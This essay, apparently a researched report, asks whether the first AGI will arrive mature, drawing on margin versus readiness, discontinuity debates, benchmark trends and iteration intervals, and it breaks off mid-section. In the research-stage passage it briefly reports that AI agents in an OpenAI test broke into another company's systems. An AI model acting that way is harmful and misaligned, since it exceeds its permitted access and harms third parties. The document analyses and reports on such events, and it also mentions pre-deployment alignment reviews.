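# Will the first artificial general intelligence arrive mature? Development speed, iteration costs and the size of training runs

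## What "mature" and "first" mean for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build one, and most of the public argument is about when they will succeed. A separate question is how capable, reliable and expensive the first one will be. It might barely reach human level, make frequent mistakes and cost more per hour than the people it could replace, then improve publicly over several years. Or the first AGI that anyone tests might already be far above human level and ready for work almost immediately.

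The difference matters because weak early versions let developers learn how such a system fails, and let governments react, while the failures still do little harm. A first AGI that arrives more or less finished leaves less time for both. "Mature AGI" is not an established term, and people who argue about the subject often mean different things by "first" as well. Separating these meanings requires some knowledge of how developers make a model.

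### From research to release

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains a vast number of adjustable numbers called parameters. A *training run* is one continuous process of adjusting them using data or feedback. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example because its *System Card* (2026), a long public document on the model's training and tests, gives dates for several of the steps.

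Development begins with research, in which staff test ideas in experiments. Many of these are small training runs whose models never leave the company. Developers publish little about this stage. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers but withholds the details as sensitive, according to passages collected in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. OpenAI has disclosed a little about its mix of large and small runs. It paused some training after agents in one of its tests broke into another company's systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28 while still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

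The next stage is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. For Mythos Preview, the data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated for the purpose. *Post-training* then trains the model further for tasks, reasoning and behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a score for the attempt determines how its parameters change. The pretraining and post-training that produce a released model make up its *final training run*.

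During a training run the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints* (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), which staff can test much as they would test the finished model. Anthropic judged from early signs in training that Mythos Preview would probably have very strong general capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before widespread internal use. Staff received an early version on February 24. They found that it could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence rather than release it to the general public.

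A developer's *development compute* is all the computing it uses to make models, including experiments, data generation, unreleased models and final training runs. The *iteration interval* is the time between one tested system and the next from the same developer.

### The threshold moves with the definition

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). They define AGI by its generality, and the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do, even if they did many of them badly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to match most human experts on most of the intellectual work that can be done at a computer. He tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November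 2026 and judged that it "almost" met this definition. So the first AGI is either at least three years old or does not exist yet, depending on the definition.

Whether the first AGI arrives mature also depends partly on how AGI is defined. If generality is enough, the first AGI was obviously immature; Musser describes the earliest large language models as barely articulate. A more demanding definition makes a mature first AGI more likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes one that requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. If memory is the last domain to reach adult level, the first system to qualify may be far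 beyond an adult in several of the other nine, and some of its apparent maturity would then come from the definition.

Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Their review attributes the gap partly to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the review, which language models drafted and RAND staff checked, gives two quite different definitions of high-level machine intelligence: machines that outperform humans at every task, and machines that handle most professions as well as a typical person. The 69-year gap is better evidence that wording affects people's answers than of a real interval between two events.

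After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was there, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). He has named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. If AGI means the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work of a capable human, those gaps are a good reason to think no public system had reached it by late 2026.

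### Margin and readiness

"Mature" combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. *Margin* is how far the first observed system exceeds the AGI threshold. *Readiness* is how little further development that system needs before it works reliably at an acceptable cost. An AGI is *mature on arrival* if it has both a large margin and high readiness when someone first observes it.

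A blog post, *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023), lists attributes of AGI that fit fairly well under margin and readiness. Quality, from mediocre human to world-class, is a matter of margin. Readiness covers most of the rest: cost, independence from human help, reliability, and the ability to cope with a real workplace. In the post's example, a human-level AGI would be a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour but would transform the economy at $1 an hour, a change in readiness with no change in quality.

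A system that solves problems no living expert can solve would have a large margin, but its readiness would be low if it needed a whole data centre to run and gave a wrong answer one time in ten, in ways only a specialist would notice. Another system might only match an average office worker, but cost a dollar an hour and run for a month without supervision. It would have high readiness and almost no margin, and could easily affect the economy more than the first.

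Something similar already happens on single tasks, where a model's output can be both impressive and unfinished. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to carry out an original study in entrepreneurship research. The model picked the question, found public data and wrote the analysis. Mollick spent less than an hour on work that he thought would have taken a person months, and on a first read he thought the result was better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long and unpublishable as it stood, and the model had not actually preregistered the study, although he had asked it to. These are one professor's impressions of one paper.

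### Scales for measuring progress

To measure a margin, some authors use *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that doubles both has four times the effective compute. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so it is only an indirect measure of the model's ability.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model can run. Sarma and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours for a 50 percent success rate.

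The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, uses 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. Good results on harder benchmarks raise the score. The units are a convention. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

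*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a follow-up to an earlier attempt to mark human level on such a scale, explains why a single scale fails. Most humans do almost perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles and score near chance on very hard science questions, while many models show the reverse. One number cannot rank humans and these models correctly on both kinds of test, so the follow-up scores four skills separately. Anyone who claims that an AGI is "far above human level" therefore needs to name the skill or give a rule for averaging across skills.

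### Four moments at which a system can be first

People use "the first AGI" to mean the system at any of four stages. First, a training checkpoint crosses the AGI threshold, perhaps without anyone knowing. Some time later, the developer tests a checkpoint and finds that it qualifies. Staff then begin to use the model in their own work, and eventually the public gets access. The system can be in a different state at each stage.

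Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it, and whether it is deployed in widely used products. "Existence" is too coarse for questions about maturity, because a capability can exist in a saved file that nobody has examined.

GPT-6 Astra went through a similar sequence with a narrower threshold, the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "critical". On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The ability must have been present before those tests, but outsiders cannot tell for how long. OpenAI confirmed the level on September 1. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that two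 days later a limited set of organisations was first to get the model, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days. The strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of testers.

Testing comes before internal use only if developers require it. Anthropic arranged its 24-hour review specially for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI now blocks internal use of Astra and similar models until they have gone through an alignment evaluation. Even after testing or using a system, people may misjudge it. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had independently delivered major research contributions, but the claims did not hold up on closer inspection. Staff could presumably also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize an AGI they already had.

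Release is also spread out. Since June 2026 Anthropic (2026) has offered one underlying model in two configurations. In the November version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it was so capable, so a late or partial release is weak evidence that a model isn't ready.

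By the time the public sees a model, its developer may have spent months improving it and may have a better one in-house. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. The public could easily first see an AGI when it is mature, even if it was clumsy when its developer first tested it. "First observed" is most useful when it refers to the developer's first test, since that is the earliest anyone could react.

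### Discontinuity, speed and timing

Arguments about maturity often turn into arguments about sudden jumps. A *discontinuity* is a single advance worth many years of earlier progress on the same measure. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, judges that large discontinuities in technology have been rare and examines reasons AGI might be an exception. Continuous progress can still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects merely very powerful AI to precede incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. The essay adds that progress without sudden jumps would count as continuous even if that gap were short.

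Even if progress is smooth, the first AGI can clear the threshold by a large margin. Suppose a developer's technology improves by one point a month and AGI begins at 100 points. The developer trains and tests a new system every ten months, and tests no checkpoints in between. Its January system scores 99 and its next, in November, scores 109. Nobody has seen a system that scores between 100 and 108, but there was no discontinuity, because the trend predicted a gain of ten points in ten months. With monthly tests, the developer would have found its first AGI in February, at 100. In this simple case, the margin cannot exceed the speed of progress multiplied by the iteration interval. Whether nine points is a lot depends on the scale. If 20 points separate a mediocre professional from a world-class one, nine points is nearly half the difference.

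Sudden or fast progress can also produce a first AGI that is barely above the threshold. Suppose a breakthrough lifts the developer from 40 points to 101 in one month. That is a discontinuity, equal to five years of ordinary progress, but the resulting system barely qualifies as AGI. If progress instead runs at ten points a month and the developer produces a new system every week, the first AGI will score at most two or three points above the threshold. Even a system that scores 109 can be too expensive or too unreliable to use, because the scores don't measure readiness.

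For a given speed and interval, the margin is the same whether a developer crosses the threshold in 2028 or in 2047. Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 is therefore compatible with either a mature or an immature first AGI.

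## Whether general intelligence must appear in weak versions first

A developer that improves its models by one point a month will build a first AGI that scores 100 or 101 points only if such a system can exist and the developer's approach would produce it. Some people doubt this because they think general intelligence depends on one discovery or one missing component, and that the first system to have it would be powerful almost at once. Others expect a long run of clumsy, partly general systems, each a little better than the one before.

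AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected the arguments for expecting a jump in progress near AGI and answered each one. Katja Grace started the collection because years of debate had changed few minds. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she found none of the arguments very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because so many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

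The collection is about discontinuities, so a reply can explain why AGI need not cause a sudden jump without settling how far above human level the first AGI will be.

### Reasons to expect a strong start

The most direct argument concerns measures that begin with the new technology. The first roller coaster set a record for joy caused by a roller coaster because the previous value was zero. Some technologies also begin at a high value. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a bird-sized one first. AI Impacts calls this "starting high" and gives three reasons why AGI might start high on measures that matter. First, AGI would be an unusually new kind of thing. Second, even a minimal AGI might be impressive, because a fully developed one would far exceed anything available now. Third, AGI might not come in versions that work badly.

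AI Impacts replies that an important new measure is nearly always part of a broader measure with a history. If AGI suddenly had some trait that could revolutionise the economy, people's ability to turn resources into profit would jump too, and such broad measures seldom do. The group also knows of no general tendency for technologies that become important to begin with a bigger step. Finally, if an ideal AGI is much smarter than a person, people already show that a lesser general intelligence can work.

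This argument works well against the idea that a powerful technology must have a powerful first version, but it is less convincing against the idea that a poor AGI cannot work. Humans show that limited general intelligence is possible, but engineers might not reach it first, and AI Impacts accepts that the human route is not particularly likely. Profit is also a slow measure of capability because it depends on prices, adoption and regulation, so the first AGI could be far better than its predecessors for some time before any economic statistic changed.

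Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm. A simple invention takes few steps to find, perhaps only one, so if it is valuable, a single step can bring an enormous gain. Some people infer that the algorithm is simple because evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. If deep learning, the method behind today's models, is already the right algorithm, developers mostly need more hardware and adjustments, and progress should be fairly smooth. If the algorithm is still undiscovered, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes believes, finding it could bring a sudden jump in progress.

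AI Impacts answers that society has invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are still rare. To change its mind, the group would need a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't refute someone who has specific evidence of a missing algorithm, and its strength depends on how rare discontinuities are.

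Human evolution is the basis for two related arguments that a modest improvement to an AI system might produce a huge gain in ability. Humans are close relatives of chimpanzees, yet only humans build rockets, and the biological changes that seem to have made this possible, including a brain about three times as large, were small. AI Impacts objects that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not rocketry, and it is unclear that humans are disproportionately better at achieving that success than earlier hominids were. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets a group accumulate discoveries, than to superior individual brains.

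The objection removes the evolutionary evidence for a jump, but it isn't evidence for gradual progress. If human abilities surged once selection happened to favour the right traits, AI could likewise surge when researchers begin training for something they had neglected. Gradualists therefore need the further premise that a competitive industry does not neglect anything so valuable for long.

AI Impacts has a better answer to the narrower question of brain size. If adding hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. A sudden gain from hardware alone would therefore require them to have missed an obvious opportunity. Developers' behavior largely fits this argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites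 an estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

The "train versus test" argument compares three uses of computing: searching for a workable AGI design, training a system of that design, and running it. People usually assume that the search takes far more computing than the training, and the training far more than the running. A developer that finds a working design should therefore already own enough hardware to train many systems and run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts replies that the copies would only replace copies of slightly worse software, as happens with any new audio player. This reply is right about quality, because a million copies of a mediocre AGI are still mediocre, and the argument is no reason to expect the first AGI to be much better than the software it replaces. The argument is relevant to readiness,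 however, because a system that takes much less computing to run than to train is closer to being affordable when it arrives.

### Ten abilities and one laggard

The argument from uneven skills is simpler than the others, and stronger on the question of margin. To replace a person at a job, a system must be good enough at everything the job requires. By the time its weakest ability is good enough, its other abilities may be far better than a person's. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive in all circumstances.

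Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and a capable human scores 100 on each. A model begins with scores of 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 55, and every score rises by one point a month.

| Month | Abilities at human level | Weakest score | Average score | Strongest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 10 | 55 | 77.5 | 100 |
| 15 | 4 of 10 | 70 | 92.5 | 115 |
| 30 | 7 of 10 | 85 | 107.5 | 130 |
| 45 | 10 of 10 | 100 | 122.5 | 145 |

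When the model becomes an AGI in month 45, it exceeds humans on nine of the ten abilities, by an average of 25 points. No ability improved suddenly, since the model was only one point weaker on each in month 44.

AI Impacts offers two replies. First, this pattern should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare, so the pattern can't often cause them. Second, people can hand over a job in parts. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts grants that some of a computer's strengths are hard to use this way. Fast reactions, for example, are of little use to a human who is still steering.

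Both replies are good reasons to doubt that an uneven AGI would transform the world overnight. But the system in month 45 is still far above human level on most of the list, however gradually it got there and however much people used its predecessors.

A developer could shrink the margin, though, by concentrating on the lagging abilities. If those are what keep a model from replacing people, they are also the most profitable ones to improve. Suppose that from month 15 the developer raises every score below 100 by three points a month. The weakest ability then reaches human level in month 25, when the strongest stands at 125 instead of 145. A real model's margin would depend on whether its weakest abilities respond to extra effort. Long-term memory was among GPT-5's worst gaps on the ten-domain scale that Sarma and colleagues describe, even though its usefulness had been obvious for years.

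### The idea of a missing component

Some people think that general intelligence is all or nothing, and compare it to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can run any program, given enough time and memory, but a system that falls just short is drastically limited. For example, a machine that can carry out a fixed list of instructions but cannot repeat a step until some condition is met cannot run most useful programs. On this view, an AGI can work out new methods for any unfamiliar problem and use them to build whatever other abilities it needs. A system missing one component of that process would have to rely on methods it learned in training.

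Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in 2008 that the gap between chimpanzees and humans may reflect such a threshold. He pictured a mechanism that gains most of its power when someone fits the final gear. Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material and a smaller amount doesn't produce a small nuclear explosion to learn from.

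The comparison with computers doesn't support a mature first AGI, however. Leaving aside their limited memory, some electronic computers of the late 1940s were Turing-complete, so they could run any program eventually. They were also slow, unreliable and the size of a room, and it took decades of ordinary engineering to make them good at running programs. People are universal in a similar sense, yet they find most new methods through long trial and error or by copying one another. So even if generality arrives all at once, the first general system could be bad at nearly everything. The threshold view also has to assume that competence follows quickly once a system is general.

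Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the most persuasive argument for future jumps. They suggest that once a model can reason coherently enough, several new abilities might appear together. Similarly, on a small scale, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers only helps once the model is large enough. But Shah and colleagues point out that this threshold is just the size at which the method overtakes plain answering, and that the method's average results improve smoothly as models grow. They conclude that crossing such thresholds will probably have little effect on overall progress, because many fields have thresholds and jumps in those fields are still rare.

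An ability's usefulness may also have a threshold. Steadily better boats make little difference to an islander until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts responds that if guns were a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew at just over 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump, although bullet speed might. AI Impacts does not know how well supported this reasoning is. If it holds for AGI, developers may pay heavily to cross the threshold early. The first AGI would then combine a large technical advance with a price few customers could justify, so it might have a large margin but would not be ready.

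### Christiano's case for weak versions

Paul Christiano expects gradual progress because a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build something valuable, and a slightly worse version would be nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. By this reasoning, an AI that helps programmers should come first, then one that redesigns itself badly, and then one that does it brilliantly.

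Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent in recent years, so AI would have to transform the economy well before the most explosive growth began. Yudkowsky expects no such four-year period. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten, so the two disagree less than their predictions suggest.

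Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about markets. Christiano assumes that developers quickly find and exploit any valuable improvement. Yudkowsky thinks people leave many valuable things undone, and that the route to AGI could include an insight whose importance only one group recognises. The industry has moved towards Christiano's assumption, since Shah and colleagues describe thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year going into general AI capabilities. The two also disagree about intelligence itself, and more investment doesn't resolve that disagreement. If a system with nine-tenths of the necessary components has much less than nine-tenths of the value, there is no useful weak version for competing developers to sell.

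The economic prediction is also an imperfect test of whether weak versions come first. Laws or slow adoption could keep a weak AGI out of most workplaces while its developer improved it. Weak versions might then come first without the early four-year doubling of output that the prediction requires.

### How often technologies jump

Several of AI Impacts' replies depend on discontinuities being rare, which the group has tried to check. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. For each trend, the researchers extrapolated past progress and measured how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If an invention raises it to 800, it has gained 100 years of progress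 at the old rate in only five years, so the researchers record a discontinuity of 95 years. They call a discontinuity "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judge that the new point clearly departs from the earlier trend.

Ten events together produced large, robust discontinuities in 32 percent of the trends. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. The researchers had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

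The same data give two very different base rates. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that each trend had a large, robust discontinuity in about 0.1 percent of years, but that such discontinuities accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. The smaller figure is the one to use for estimating the chance of a jump next year. The larger is more relevant to the first AGI, because AGI is a level of ability. A jump worth a century of progress passes through many levels at once, so any particular level is much more likely to fall inside a jump than any particular year is. The 14 percent figure is probably too high because of how the trends were selected, but it is still far from negligible.

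Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts wrote its list of arguments before this finding, and described the base rate as extremely low, mentioning only about five verified cases of jumps worth more than ten years of progress. Its replies that rely on discontinuities being rare, including those to the one-algorithm and uneven-skills arguments, are therefore somewhat weaker now.

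Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Counting discontinuities of at least ten years and including doubtful cases, these trends averaged 4.6 each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. A feature can jump because one person wants it to. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years.

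The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is the closest historical parallel to the uneven-skills argument. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But a crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles, and for sixteen years planes got faster while their range was too short. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight, they travelled about four times as fast as the record liner, which put them 351 years ahead of the trend. Similarly, if one necessary ability grows slowly, the first AGI could be highly capable when it arrives, even though weaker systems came before it. People who track the separate abilities could predict this, just as Grace thinks a careful observer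 of rocket trends could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

Little of this history comes from AI. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in labelling images, had no discontinuities of ten years or more. The researchers had only two years of earlier image-labelling results to extrapolate from.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

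Google DeepMind's safety plans depend on a form of gradualism that Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing, data and research effort. This puts no limit on progress per month, because capabilities may grow suddenly if those inputs do. AI systems that do AI research could add so much effort that capabilities seem to jump within a short time. The paper also defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which leaves a lot of room for weaker general systems that don't qualify.

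They attribute smooth progress to the way large research efforts divide into many smaller problems. If all the problems must be solved, a breakthrough on one still leaves overall progress limited by the others. If different solutions can substitute for each other, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and it varies proportionally less than each contribution does. Researchers also tend to try the easiest ideas first, which makes a single decisive insight harder to find later.

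This reasoning fits a system that is general because it has many parts. It is least convincing in the case that worries Yudkowsky, where one component has been holding back all the others. Removing that bottleneck lets the system use all the capability the other components had already built up. The authors allow for this to some extent. They think a radically different training method could bring a discontinuous improvement, but they consider it unlikely.

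They also cite experiments on language models. In one, researchers predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing needed to train it. Another found that scores on broad benchmarks were predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing increased tenfold, which is imprecise but rules out most jumps from failure to mastery.

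Progress on individual tasks is less regular. Models sometimes make no progress on a task over a wide range of sizes and then improve abruptly, which researchers call *emergence*. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step and found only a few. They describe two of them, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that its designers had picked because it was hard for language models. Each step involved about ten times more computing than the one before, so smaller steps might have shown smoother improvement.

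Scoring rules can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer consists of ten words and a model earns a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each word right half the time, it will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent accuracy per word, it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues don't think this fully settles the question, because users usually care whether the whole answer is right. Researchers may also realize that they should track a smoother measure, such as per-word accuracy, only after they have seen the jump.

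### The record up to late 2026

People used language models widely for years before anyone could plausibly claim that one met a demanding definition of AGI. The models wrote code, drafted letters and answered questions, often badly. This is strong evidence against any view that partly general systems are almost worthless until the last component is added.

Broad measures have risen without a large jump. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score was 125.8 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate, and its later data give about 14. From GPT-5 to Astra, the pace was about 16 points a year. At 15 points a year, a single advance would have to add 150 points to be a ten-year discontinuity,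 and the best score rose only 41 points from GPT-4 to Astra. The speed-up in 2024 is a reason for some caution, because in 14 of the 15 historical trends whose pace changed sharply, Grace found a discontinuity at the same time as at least one of the changes. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Scores on a single benchmark, however, can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9 percent on the same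 day with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI.

Both records can be accurate, because a benchmark covers only a limited band of difficulty. A test might have a hundred problems that all lie between 155 and 162 points on the index. If models solved every problem below their own level and the index climbed by 15 points a year, the test score would stay at zero for years, rise to 100 in under six months and stay there. Real models are less consistent, so their scores follow a gentler S-shaped curve. The index avoids this pattern because it combines many benchmarks, and a few are usually in the steep part of the curve while others are near zero or their maximum. A new benchmark is also likely to start near zero, because a test that existing models can already pass is of little use for measuring the next ones.

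The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this explanation quite well. If they are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 on July 24 and 1.7 on September 3. That is an increase of about 86-fold in the first period, which lasted four months or a little more, and about fourfold in the next six weeks. In both periods the odds grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 3 per month, so the rise of more than 60 percentage points contains no obvious break. The calculation uses only three scores, from two companies' models, and the first is so close to zero that a small error would change the result. More importantly, nobody could have done the calculation in March, when there was only one score, so the smooth trend was of little help to anyone who needed to know when models would pass this test.

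ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar puzzle without prior training on it, which is close to what the threshold view means by generality. One model scored much higher on this test than its predecessors, yet its score on the broad index is about what the earlier trend would have predicted. Either this kind of learning isn't the missing component, or acquiring it brings a less sudden gain in power than the threshold view predicts.

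A defender of the threshold view can still say that every system so far is below the threshold, and that their smooth progress can't be used to predict what happens above it. Memory and continual learning, which Hassabis lists as unsolved, are plausible candidates for the last component. If either is the last component, it would be added to models that already surpass most people at programming or mathematics. Like Alcock and Brown's aeroplane, the first AGI would then have weak predecessors that had been in use for years. It would also have a large lead over humans on everything except the ability that had held it back.

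## How development speed and the interval between models set the size of the first step

Uneven skills are one source of margin. The time between tested systems is another, and it would give the first AGI a margin even if all its abilities improved together.

The earlier example of a developer that tested a system every ten months is one case of a simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result. In the model, capability rises at a steady rate *g*, and the developer tests a new system at regular intervals of length *T*. Each system then scores *gT* more than the last, and the AGI threshold lies somewhere in one of these gaps. If it lies just under the new system's score, the margin is almost zero. If it lies just above the old system's score, the margin is almost *gT*. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, so developers can't time their tests to match it. Every position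 in the gap is therefore about equally likely, and the average margin is *gT*/2.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a developer that tests a new system every eight weeks will overshoot the threshold by at most 2.3 points, and by about 1.2 on average. If it tests one system a year, the maximum is 15 points and the average is 7.5. A finished model reflects research from some months earlier, but this doesn't change the overshoot, because if every model is six months behind, successive models are still *gT* apart.

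Real models give some idea of how large these steps are. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks apart, and Epoch AI scores them at 156.5 and 158.7. Their 90 percent confidence intervals overlap, so the index can barely distinguish them. Fifteen points is roughly the distance from Claude Opus 4 (143.0, May 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8 (157.7, May 2026). It is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about eight points. The index's best score also rose by about eight points between March and September 2026, while the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost zero to more than 60 percent. A developer that tested one system a year could therefore miss the whole period in which models learned to do a particular kind of task.

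### Two effects of costly iteration

A round of development can use a lot of time, money or scarce hardware. The more each round uses, the fewer rounds a developer can run and the further apart its systems will be, which raises the margin. But developers also use these rounds to find and fix faults, so a new system stays unfinished for longer when each round uses more.

Suppose the first AGI needs six rounds of repairs before it is reliable and affordable. The repairs take 11 months for a developer that needs eight weeks per round, and six years for one that needs a year. The slower developer's AGI probably exceeds the threshold for AGI by a larger margin when it first appears, but it also takes much longer to become practical. Slow iteration is therefore a reason to expect the first AGI to be strong, but not to expect it to be mature on arrival.

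The conclusion changes for someone who ignores an AGI until it works well. In the second case, six more years of progress would go into the system before that person noticed it, so it could be far above the threshold. People who disagree about whether costly iteration makes a mature AGI more likely may be thinking of different moments, either when a system first crosses the threshold or when it first works well.

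Rounds don't all take the same amount of time, however. A developer might need a year to pretrain a new model but only a month to repair one through post-training. Its first AGI could then exceed the threshold by up to 15 points and need only six months of repairs. That AGI would be closer to mature on arrival, especially if repairs made to earlier models carry over to new ones. Even then, a developer with a long interval between models gets less experience with each level of ability. In the time it takes to gain 15 points, a developer that releases a model every eight weeks sees about six or seven systems fail, while a developer on a yearly schedule sees only one.

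Slow iteration may also reduce *g*, because developers learn from each system what to try next. If doubling the interval cuts the rate of progress by a quarter, the largest possible margin rises by half instead of doubling.

Testing also takes time. MirrorCode, a benchmark described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), gives models weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. During a four-week test, the developer's technology would advance by more than a point. More capable systems will probably need longer tests, so testing could limit how short the interval gets even if training becomes cheap.

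### The longest worthwhile training run

If a developer trains one model at a time and tests only the finished model, the interval between models cannot be shorter than the training run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that there is a limit to how long a run should last, because someone who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms and may overtake a run already under way.

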